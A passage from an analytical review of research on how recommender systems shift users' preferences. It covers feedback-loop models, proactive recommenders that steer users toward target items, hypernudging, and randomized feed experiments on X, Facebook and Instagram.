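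Recommenders trained only once made similar users' choices slightly too alike, but the choices then returned to the ideal level. Recommenders retrained at every step kept making the choices more alike, without a matching gain in value to the users. This happened with every recommender tested except random selection and the ideal one. The users who got the least value from a system were generally those whose choices it had made most like those of similar users.

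The result here depends on how strongly position affects choice. Under the formula, a user will take the first item over the tenth unless she values the tenth more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues say that their results held for other versions of the position effect. Without any position effect, though, users would choose what they valued most from everything on offer. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to account for what the system had shown users raised the value they got and made their choices less alike.

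### When clicks feed the taste

In Jiang and colleagues' model, the user's taste itself changes. They call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point, and they prove that this happens when a system keeps showing the same item, provided that interest above some level always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling. These mild conditions guarantee only that interest will sooner or later pass any limit, and it may come back. To prove that interest eventually passes any limit for good, they also assume that its steps are limited in size and that the average outward push doesn't fade.

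The simulation had one user and 100 items, and a recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. Recommenders that picked items for the user's interest in them, or for growth in that interest, soon showed only the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than two standard learning algorithms that had to estimate them. Random selection also drove interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. A more accurate model can therefore change a user more, even though nobody has trained it to do so.

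These results follow largely from the update rule. Because the steps up and down are the same size, interest tends to grow in anything the user clicks on more than half the time and to shrink in everything else. If football had started at 45 per cent in the video app, showing more of it would have lowered her interest. Jiang and colleagues also drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered interest and pulled it back towards the middle. The recommenders narrowed their choice to the items for which a click raised interest.

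An appendix to their paper describes a case in which interest can level off under repetition. If interest goes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b each time the system shows an item, it settles at −b/k whenever k lies between −2 and 0. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, a viewer who starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while one who starts at 5 goes to 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375. Both approach 2 as the app keeps showing them football. Whether retraining amplifies a taste therefore depends on how people respond to repetition, which was assumed in the simulation, not measured.

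Adding new items slowed the drift in the simulation. If the catalogue grew in proportion to time, random selection and the two learning algorithms no longer showed any one item often enough to push interest in it to an extreme. The recommenders that were given the user's interests, or how those interests grew, still pushed them to extremes. The remedy also assumes that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another. A steady supply of new football clips wouldn't help a viewer who was becoming attached to football in general.

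### Users who resist

People may notice that a feed is changing them and use it differently. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her neighbours' current opinions and, if she clicks on it, the recommended content.

If we leave out the neighbours, her own last opinion takes their place. The weights might then be 0.4 on her original opinion, 0.3 on her last one and 0.3 on the content. She starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion moves to 0.3, 0.39 and 0.417, and settles near 0.43. If she then stops clicking, each step leaves three-sevenths of the remaining shift, and she soon returns almost to 0.

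Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare a user with a fixed click probability to one who divides hers by a constant whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the content and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her original view, her click probability eventually falls to zero. The platform then stops influencing her directly, though it can still influence her through neighbours who click. She loses the enjoyment of the content, so clicking less is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion.

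The model makes it easier for the user to resist in two ways. Her original opinion always keeps its weight, so even if she always clicks, she can't drift without limit as the user in Jiang and colleagues' model can. She also knows exactly what she used to think, whereas a real person whose views have shifted gradually may not notice the change.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers a user whose tastes are fixed but who spends longest on things she values least. Her deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. Suppose she stays ten minutes whenever she opens gossip, and four minutes with the calm music she would rather have, which she always opens. An app that maximises time spent will offer her gossip unless she refuses it more than six times in ten, which brings its average below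 four minutes per offer.

With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while for the others the algorithm's objective prevails. The horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can signal dislike in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them. The analysis assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and responds optimally, so it leaves out the gradual retraining in which a real system might infer the wrong preference from a refusal.

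### The sleep reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment with real users in which a campaign to reduce viewing increased it. The experiment ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The average user receives about 400 videos a day, so this was a very small change.

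Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the others. In the campaign week, the boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 92.85 per cent of the average user's late-night use. The rise relative to their own usual use was probably smaller, because the boost could reach only people who were on the app after 1 a.m., and they probably already used it more than average at that hour.

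Late-night use was 6.9 per cent higher in the week after the campaign and still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth. Total use stayed just under 1 per cent higher for six weeks, although three of those weekly estimates were only marginally significant.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that it was wrong. In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that suits a user best and m is the platform's estimate of it. After a period of data, the new estimate is

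(1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Because updates are costly, the platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose θ is 0.6, m is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary data with ω = 0.1 would move the estimate to 0.33, and nothing would change. Data from the campaign with ω = 0.5 would move it to 0.45, and the platform would then show more of what the user had wanted all along.

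Several findings fit this account. The mix of recommended videos changed and stayed changed after the boost ended. Topics that users who strongly liked celebrity videos already tended to see, such as games and anime, generally gained the most, while books and cars declined. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranker doesn't control, was unaffected. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminder had merely persuaded or amused people, its effect would have been brief and the feed wouldn't have changed so widely.

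Other findings fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in the feed was only 0.58 per cent higher than in the comparison group, while the share of games was 3.89 per cent higher. If the recommender had mainly learned of a demand for celebrities, we might expect celebrity videos to show the larger increase. The ranker also takes the time of day into account, so part of the new mix could reflect more viewing at night. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates have that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

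### Did the viewers' tastes change?

The model holds θ fixed, so it can't be used to answer this. The most relevant evidence is that users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended, in almost every subject. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this increase should have been concentrated in related subjects, and it wasn't. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each subject. But the same pattern would appear if users had become keener on short videos in general, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a stronger connection to the platform.

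The lack of any effect on live-streams is evidence against a general attachment to the app, but it is weak evidence about whether people formed a habit of watching short videos in bed. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But people could have formed a new habit while the feed also changed. Better recommendations could have kept people up during the campaign week, and some might then have kept staying up out of habit. A slow decline over eight weeks is consistent with either a fading habit or a recommender that gradually revised what it had learned.

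One clip of under thirty seconds, urging people to go to bed, is unlikely to have directly given them a lasting taste for late-night video. If their tastes did change, the weeks of altered recommendations that followed are a more plausible cause. The experiment randomised only the boost, so it can't separate the effect of the clip from the effect of those recommendations. The platform could have separated them by blocking the campaign's data from retraining for half of the boosted users. Even then, a lasting difference between the halves could have come from better matching or changed tastes, and the experiment included no questions about what users wanted.

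## Recommenders built to change what users want

Luo and colleagues' sleep reminders changed people's viewing in a way the platform hadn't intended. Since 2022, other researchers have designed recommenders to change users' interests on purpose, which they call influential or proactive recommendation. The platform picks an item or subject that a user doesn't yet care about, and the system searches for a series of recommendations that will lead her to like it. The evidence that this works comes almost entirely from simulated users and models fitted to old logs.

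### A path to a chosen film

*Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that is given a user's viewing history and a target item that is new to her. The system must produce a sequence of items that starts close to her present interests and ends at the target. Each item should bring her nearer to the target and still be something she would accept at that point. The method is intended for commercial uses such as promoting new products to people who would ignore a plain advertisement.

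The algorithm builds the path one item at a time:

1. A model takes the history, the target and the path so far, and picks the next item.
2. The algorithm adds that item to the path.
3. It stops if the item is the target or if the path has reached its maximum length, which was 20 in the main tests. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

Zhu and colleagues trained the model, a transformer, on stretches of at least 20 items cut from real histories. They treated the last item of each stretch as the target. The model learned to predict each item from the earlier ones and the target, so it learned what people who ended up at a given film had usually watched before it. It also learned each user's "impressionability", a number that sets how much weight the target gets when the model chooses her next item.

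In an example from the film-rating site MovieLens, a user had last watched the action film *Bulletproof*, and the target was a comedy, *Mille bolle blu*. The system recommended six action films, then *Space Jam*, which is both an adventure film and a comedy, then three more comedies and finally the target.

The simplest measure of success is the share of paths that contain the target within 20 steps. The algorithm's success rate was 25.9 per cent on MovieLens and 14.2 per cent on listening data from Last.fm, compared with 7.3 and 6.3 per cent for the best adapted version of an ordinary recommender. But the test assumes that users accept every recommendation, so the success rate only measures how often the algorithm recommends the target within 20 steps. A system that always recommended the target immediately would score 100 per cent.

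The second measure, increase of interest, concerns the user's likely reaction:

increase of interest = log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)

The probabilities come from an evaluator, a separate recommender that Zhu and colleagues trained on the logs to predict a user's next choice. The average increase was 2.61 on MovieLens and 0.57 on Last.fm. If these are natural logarithms, the predicted probability of choosing the target typically rose about fourteenfold on MovieLens and by a factor of 1.8 on Last.fm.

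A third measure, perplexity, is meant to show whether the path is smooth. It depends on the probability the evaluator assigns to each item on the path, which on MovieLens was typically about 0.7 per cent. That is much higher than chance, since there were 3,415 films to choose from. But it is the probability that the user would watch that film next, out of the whole catalogue, and we can infer little from it about whether she would accept the film if the system offered it.

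### Guidance after each click

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, object to the assumption that users accept everything. Their system waits for a reaction to each recommendation before it chooses the next. It represents the user's tastes and each item as vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how well two of them match by their inner product. If e_u is the user's vector, e_i that of a candidate item and e_j that of the target, the candidate's score is

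score = p × g, where g = (e_i − e_u) · e_j

Here p is the estimated probability that she clicks on the candidate, and g measures how far a click would move her towards the target. The formula for g assumes that each click moves her vector a fixed fraction of the way to the item's vector.

Suppose the video app wants to interest a football fan in cookery. She would probably click on another football clip (p = 0.8), but it would move her slightly away from cookery (g = −0.1), so it scores −0.08. A cookery lesson would move her a long way towards it (g = 0.6), but she would probably ignore it (p = 0.1), so it scores 0.06. A clip about what footballers eat (p = 0.5, g = 0.3) scores 0.15, so the app shows her that one. If she clicks, her estimated tastes move towards cookery and the lesson becomes a better choice. A company can add this score to an existing recommender without retraining it.

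Bi and colleagues tested the method on about 6,000 simulated users, with 50 randomly chosen targets and 20 recommendations per user for each target. The average match between user and target rose by 0.265, on a scale where identical tastes score 1. Zhu and colleagues' model raised it by 0.065, and a simple rule that favours items resembling the target raised it by 0.208. Users clicked on 40 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 56 per cent under an ordinary recommender.

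The simulation makes the task easier than it would be with real people. Whenever a simulated user clicks, her true vector moves a fifth of the way to the item's vector:

e_u becomes 0.8 e_u + 0.2 e_i

The method assumes this same kind of change, so the system starts with a correct model of how the simulated users change, except that they can also get bored with a subject. The results show that the system can exploit such a rule when users follow it, but they don't show whether any real people do.

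### Steering through friends

Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, try to influence a user through the people she trusts. Besides showing her the target item, the system shows it to those of her neighbours in the network whose interest in it is likely to make her click. A model first estimates her probability of clicking for different sets of neighbours who have seen the item. A search then looks for the set that maximises

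(sum of the target users' click probabilities) − λ × (damage to the neighbours' experience)

The item may displace something the neighbours would have preferred. The damage is the resulting fall in the ratings that an ordinary recommender predicts for their lists, and λ sets how much the damage counts.

The tests used ratings and trust links from three review sites, but simulated the users' reactions. With groups of 50 target users and no limit on the damage, the method raised click probabilities by an average of 5.9 per cent on Ciao, 29.7 per cent on Epinions and 27.9 per cent on FilmTrust, compared with what the users' own interests would have produced. The best alternative lowered them by 5.6 per cent on Ciao, but raised them by 21.3 per cent on Epinions and 19.3 per cent on FilmTrust.

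These figures depend heavily on how much influence the simulation gives to neighbours. A user's probability of clicking is

σ(η + βΔ)

where σ converts any number into a probability, η is her predicted rating minus 3, Δ is the combined pull of her neighbours, and β is the strength of that pull. In the main results β was 10. Take a user with an η of 0, who would click half the time by herself. If one moderately close neighbour who likes the item gives a Δ of 0.5, her probability of clicking jumps to 99 per cent. With a β of 1 it would rise only to 62 per cent. At that strength, in the tests on Ciao, the method still raised click probabilities but did worse than one of the simpler alternatives.

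The simulation also leaves η fixed. The user becomes more likely to click because of her neighbours, while her own interest in the item doesn't change. The results concern a change in behaviour without a preference shift, although Pan and colleagues describe the method as steering users' interests.

### Planning with language models and reinforcement learning

Later systems plan further ahead, and several use language models to do so. In Wang et al. (2024), one language model writes the path of recommendations and others simulate the users.

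*Tunable LLM-based Proactive Recommendation Agent* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds the ability to react to feedback. One language model picks the next item, and a second writes advice for it after each user reaction. In one example, a user has responded well to the game *Call of Juarez* and the target is *Eidolon*, so the second model suggests more open-world games with similar gameplay. A third model estimates the long-term value of each choice, which helps train the other two. The reward combines smooth transitions, progress towards the target and simulated acceptance. The paper reports an average gain of 38 per cent over earlier methods in raising interest in a target.

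*ProRec-Video*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), presents a system that tries to interest a viewer in a whole subject at a pace adjusted to her. It estimates her receptivity from how varied her recent viewing has been, and uses that estimate to limit the size of each step on the path to the subject. For each new interest, it selects some videos to introduce the subject and others to consolidate it. Language models acting as viewers then like, dislike or comment on the videos, and the system revises the path. The main reported result is an 85 per cent success rate in moving viewers to a new interest. On one of the two datasets, however, the rate was 68.6 per cent for target interests and 45.6 per cent for single target items, compared with 56.1 per cent for items using a basic shortest-path method.

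Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, go back to a small transformer and train it by reinforcement learning on whole paths. The reward is a weighted sum of the increase of interest, the target's rise in the ranking and the predicted acceptance of each item along the way. Standard training produced nearly identical paths of the maximum length for every user, because any extra item earned some reward on average. If each item adds 0.3, for example, a path of ten earns 3.0 and a path of three earns 0.9, so the quickest way to increase the reward is to lengthen the path. Subtracting the average reward from every step removes this advantage, and on MovieLens the paths then settled at about four items.

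On logs from the games shop Steam, training raised the increase of interest from 0.42 to 1.12 but lowered predicted acceptance from 75 to 56 per cent. On Amazon book data, it improved both.

The initial model already had much of the ability to steer before this training, though it had learned only to imitate sequences from the logs. When Hou and colleagues sampled ten of its paths for each MovieLens user and kept the best, the average increase of interest was 3.36, compared with 2.85 for the finished system. A platform with such a model and an evaluator could therefore get similar scores just by generating several paths and choosing among them.

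### What a simulated viewer can show

An evaluator trained on logs can show a large increase in interest when nobody's interests have changed. Suppose 100 people have watched only action films. Twenty of them also like comedy, though their records don't show it. Those twenty have an 80 per cent chance of watching *Space Jam* and a 50 per cent chance of watching the target comedy, while the others have a 5 per cent chance of watching each. Watching one film doesn't change anyone's taste.

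Without further information about a user, the right prediction is a 14 per cent chance that they would watch the target. In the log, 16 comedy lovers and 4 others watch *Space Jam*, and 41 per cent of these 20 people would watch the target. An evaluator trained on that log therefore predicts a 41 per cent chance for anyone who has seen *Space Jam*. Suppose a steering system puts *Space Jam* on everyone's path, and the test assumes that all 100 users accept it. The evaluator's prediction rises to 41 per cent for each of them, so the measured increase of interest is log(0.41/0.14), or 1.07, even though still only 14 of them would watch the target.

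People in the log chose to watch *Space Jam*, which revealed their taste, whereas the test simply assumes that users on the path watch it. The evaluator treats both as the same evidence. Counting only people who really clicked would correct the prediction, but the system would then have found people who already liked comedies, not changed anyone's taste.

Impressionability has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues found that it varied between users and took this to confirm that some people are easier to influence. But the model learned impressionability from logs in which no path recommender was leading anyone to a target, so it may reflect how closely a person's viewing resembles the routes other people took rather than how that person would respond to persuasion.

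The evaluators also predict behaviour only roughly. Zhu and colleagues used the most accurate of four, and its top 20 predictions included the user's actual next item for 26.4 per cent of people on MovieLens and 4.9 per cent on Last.fm. Different evaluators can also give very different results. On Steam, the increase of interest for Hou and colleagues' system was 1.12 under the evaluator used in training and 0.20 under one the system had not encountered. The system still beat its rivals under the second evaluator, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that it hadn't merely exploited quirks of the first. That is a reasonable conclusion about the ranking, but both evaluators learned from the same kind of records and could both mistake a taste the user already had for one that the sequence of recommendations created.

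Language models that play users have a different weakness, because their reactions show how a model expects people to respond. Those reactions need checking against the reactions of real people who have followed such a path. Zhu and colleagues recognise that their evaluator may be biased, and suggest a trial on a live platform or an experiment with human participants. Researchers could isolate the effect of the path by giving it to a random half of the participants, leaving the rest with their ordinary feed, and offering everyone the target some weeks later.

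### Nudges that adapt to the user

Digital nudging is a broader field that studies how the design of an interface influences choices. Its main types would look like this in the video app:

- *Defaults*: the next video plays unless the viewer stops it.
- *Order*: cookery clips come ahead of football in the feed.
- *Framing*: a recipe's label says "90 per cent fat-free" instead of "10 per cent fat".
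- *Social cues*: a note says that three of her friends watched the video.

In their survey *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2021), Jesse and Jannach collected 87 nudging mechanisms and found that researchers had studied only a small fraction of them in recommenders. They consider recommendations themselves to be nudges, because a recommender determines which options are easy to find.

A nudge can change what people choose without changing what they want. If a canteen puts the salad in front of the lasagne, more people may take salad, but they may go back to lasagne once the canteen moves the salad. A path recommender that aims to change tastes succeeds only if the viewer still wants comedies after the path ends. The tests by Zhu and colleagues don't measure whether her interest lasts, since they estimate it immediately after the last item.

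In *Hypernudge*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) uses the salad example to contrast fixed nudges with hypernudges, which rely on large-scale data analysis. She argues that hypernudges are far more powerful because they are networked, pervasive and continuously updated. Bi and colleagues' method fits this description well because it recalculates after each click, and ProRec-Video also adjusts the size of each step to the individual.

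Hypernudges may differ in kind from ordinary nudges because they can learn what works on a particular person and change course when something fails. They are also hard for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can see where a cafeteria puts the salad, but two users may never receive the same sequence of recommendations. But a good salesman also adapts to his customer, and nobody else hears the conversation. On that view, software mainly adds scale and speed. How much stronger adaptive nudges are is an empirical question that simulations can't answer if they assume how users respond.

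### One calculation, several aims

In simplified form, these path recommenders look for the path that maximises

log P(target | history + path) + λ × (average acceptability of the items on the path)

where λ sets how much weight acceptability gets. The target can be anything in the catalogue, and the calculation stays the same whatever the reason for choosing it. The reasons do affect what would count as success.

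| Aim | Possible target | What success would require |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | A newly licensed jazz album | She buys it or keeps listening to it |
| Widening tastes | A subject she never watches | She takes it up and keeps her other interests |
| Improving health | Videos of healthy recipes | She eats better |
| Reducing hostility | Calm debates between political opponents | She treats opponents with less hostility |

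Zhu and colleagues justify their system mainly by its commercial value. Bi and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues say their systems could counter feeds that narrow people's interests and polarise their opinions. Hou and colleagues give both kinds of reason, opening with a streaming service that wants listeners for its exclusive jazz catalogue and closing with a way to help users explore new interests or achieve specific goals.

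Chen and colleagues give a health example in which the path goes from nutrition tips to healthy recipes. The instruction for that step is to recommend videos on low-calorie or high-protein meals "to guide the user's focus subtly". Wang and colleagues cite as related work some chat systems that detect and respond to problematic behaviour by users, a purpose closer to reducing hostility.

The measures of users' interest don't test these justifications. Zhu and colleagues, Bi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all chose targets at random, and a path to a gambling video could score as well as a path to a cookery lesson. Viewing records also can't show whether people who watch recipe videos eat better, or whether people who watch calm debates are kinder to their opponents.

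Even the claim that a recommender widens users' tastes needs a separate measure of whether they keep their old ones. In Bi and colleagues' simulation, each click reduces the weight of the user's earlier tastes by a fifth. At a click rate of 40 per cent, a user clicks about eight times in 20 rounds, which leaves her original tastes with a weight of 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, if we ignore boredom. The items she clicks on may match some of those tastes, but the paper's measure doesn't account for this, so a viewer who gave up football for cookery could score as well as one who came to enjoy both.

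In the commercial examples, the platform chooses the target. A listener who wanted to get into jazz could also choose jazz as the target herself, and the same software could give her the same sequence of recommendations.

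## What experiments on real platforms show about changed users

Since 2020, several teams have gone beyond simulated viewers by altering the feeds of thousands of real people at random and then surveying them. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Recommendations change people.
- The change lasts once the recommendations stop.
- The system came to favour those recommendations because they change people.

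Suppose the video app shows a viewer a lot of football and she becomes a fan. To show that the clips changed her, researchers need a comparison group that saw less football by chance. To show that the change lasts, they have to give both groups the same feed again and still find a difference weeks later. To show why the app showed her football, they need evidence about its training, because a survey of viewers can't distinguish an app that predicted a click today and made her a fan by accident from one that had learned that fans click more.

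### Seven weeks on X's feed

X offers two feeds. One shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The other, the default, uses an algorithm to reorder those posts and add some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the two in an experiment in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each a feed, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and 85 per cent said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

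Before the experiment, 76 per cent of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Because feeds were assigned at random, the experiment measured both what happens when people who had been avoiding the algorithm start to use it and what happens when people who are used to it stop. At the end, the four groups compared as follows, in per cent.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
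|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up a 4.7-point larger share of people's policy priorities. People were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. (Rounding makes two of these differences look slightly larger in the table.) Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

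The individual estimates are imprecise, because only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. The evidence is stronger for an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004). If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

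Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. These estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas views on current events are easier to influence. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

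The browser extension that some participants installed recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was 21.5 per cent in the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent in the algorithmic one.

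The experiment is good evidence that a commercial feed can change its users. The survey shows a change in political opinions, but we can't tell how much of it was a change in preferences. Someone who comes to believe that crime is rising may give it higher priority while caring about safety exactly as much as before. The question about the Trump investigations is also more about how people judge events than what they want.

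### Why switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect

When people stopped using the algorithm, any shift to the right it had caused did not reverse. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Long-standing users of the algorithm who switched to the chronological feed kept following much the same accounts. That feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so it still showed them posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm.

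The extension recorded the chronological feed even for people who were using the algorithm, so part of this account could be checked directly. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, a relative increase of 60 per cent. No such difference existed before the experiment, so the algorithm had changed what these people would see without it.

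A viewer of the video app could be in the same position. If she subscribed to six football channels while the app was promoting football, a plain list of new videos from her subscriptions would still be full of football. How much football she kept watching would then depend on her subscriptions as well as her tastes.

For opinions, the evidence of persistence is less direct because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by combining results from two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The group that had chosen the chronological feed was slightly older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways. For example, people who turn off an algorithm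 may want more control and may react differently to the same posts.

The table offers some further support. On all three opinions, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had an early effect that lasted, but the similarity could be partly a coincidence, since the two groups differed at the start.

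Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation too, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. The sleep-reminder experiment tracked users after the campaign ended, but it recorded only their viewing, not their opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

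The best-known evidence against strong effects comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms and increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw, but it had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

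In other experiments in the collaboration, political attitudes also stayed the same when the researchers reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared content, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess.

The main published criticism is that the comparison group's feed was not the one Facebook users had at other times. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. They also found, in separate Facebook data, that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

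Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the share was 10 per cent in the chronological feed, for example, it was 5.9 per cent in the algorithmic feed. Without a 24 per cent reduction from the emergency measures, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 7.8 per cent, which is 22 per cent lower than in the chronological feed instead of 41. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the amount of misinformation in circulation was changing.

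The comparison feed also changed during the experiment. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked memo he co-wrote with other staff of the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. The memo describes 12 of Facebook's 63 emergency measures. On 30 November, Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, and in early December it withdrew some measures against probable hate speech and incitement. The experiment ran until 23 December. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

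Guess and colleagues replied in the same journal. According to *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024), they accepted that the comparison feed had changed and that this might limit how far the results generalize, but denied that it invalidated them. Their study compared a chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and they agreed that readers shouldn't extend its conclusions to other versions of the algorithm.

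That reply is reasonable, because random assignment still gives a fair comparison of two feeds when one of them keeps changing. But the finding of no effect on attitudes then applies to an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered to suppress some of the content people worry about most. The ordinary algorithm might have had a larger effect, or it might also have had none.

The experiment on X suggests another limit of the Meta results, which would remain even if Meta had changed nothing. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it, and doing the same on X had no effect on opinions either. If years of ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they thought, three months without it might have made little difference. The Meta results fit equally well with an algorithm that never influenced anyone's politics. To distinguish these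 explanations, researchers would have had to switch the algorithm on for people who weren't using it, as Gauthier and colleagues did. The platforms also differ, so an effect found on X in 2023 might not have occurred on Facebook in 2020.

### Reranking hostile posts

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, but experimenters can instead leave the platform's algorithm running and move particular posts. In an experiment on X published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that moving such posts down for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

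This result and that of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm had no effect on the same kind of measure, can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that both contained hostile posts and differed in many other ways, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party. A feed can contain posts that polarise people without making them more polarised overall than the available alternative would.

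Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, in which their own extension altered the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added credible news, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one introduced posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

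Across the five alternatives, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States this gap has been growing by roughly 0.6 points a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of that growth. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

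Stray and colleagues call the improvement sustainable because a platform could run such a ranking indefinitely. The experiment didn't test whether people would keep their milder feelings after returning to the normal feed, because the final survey took place while the altered ranking was still running, in the week before the presidential inauguration in January 2025. The effect could also be larger if a whole platform used the ranking, as Stray and colleagues expect, because the extension didn't change feeds on phones and gave the people who write posts no reason to write differently.

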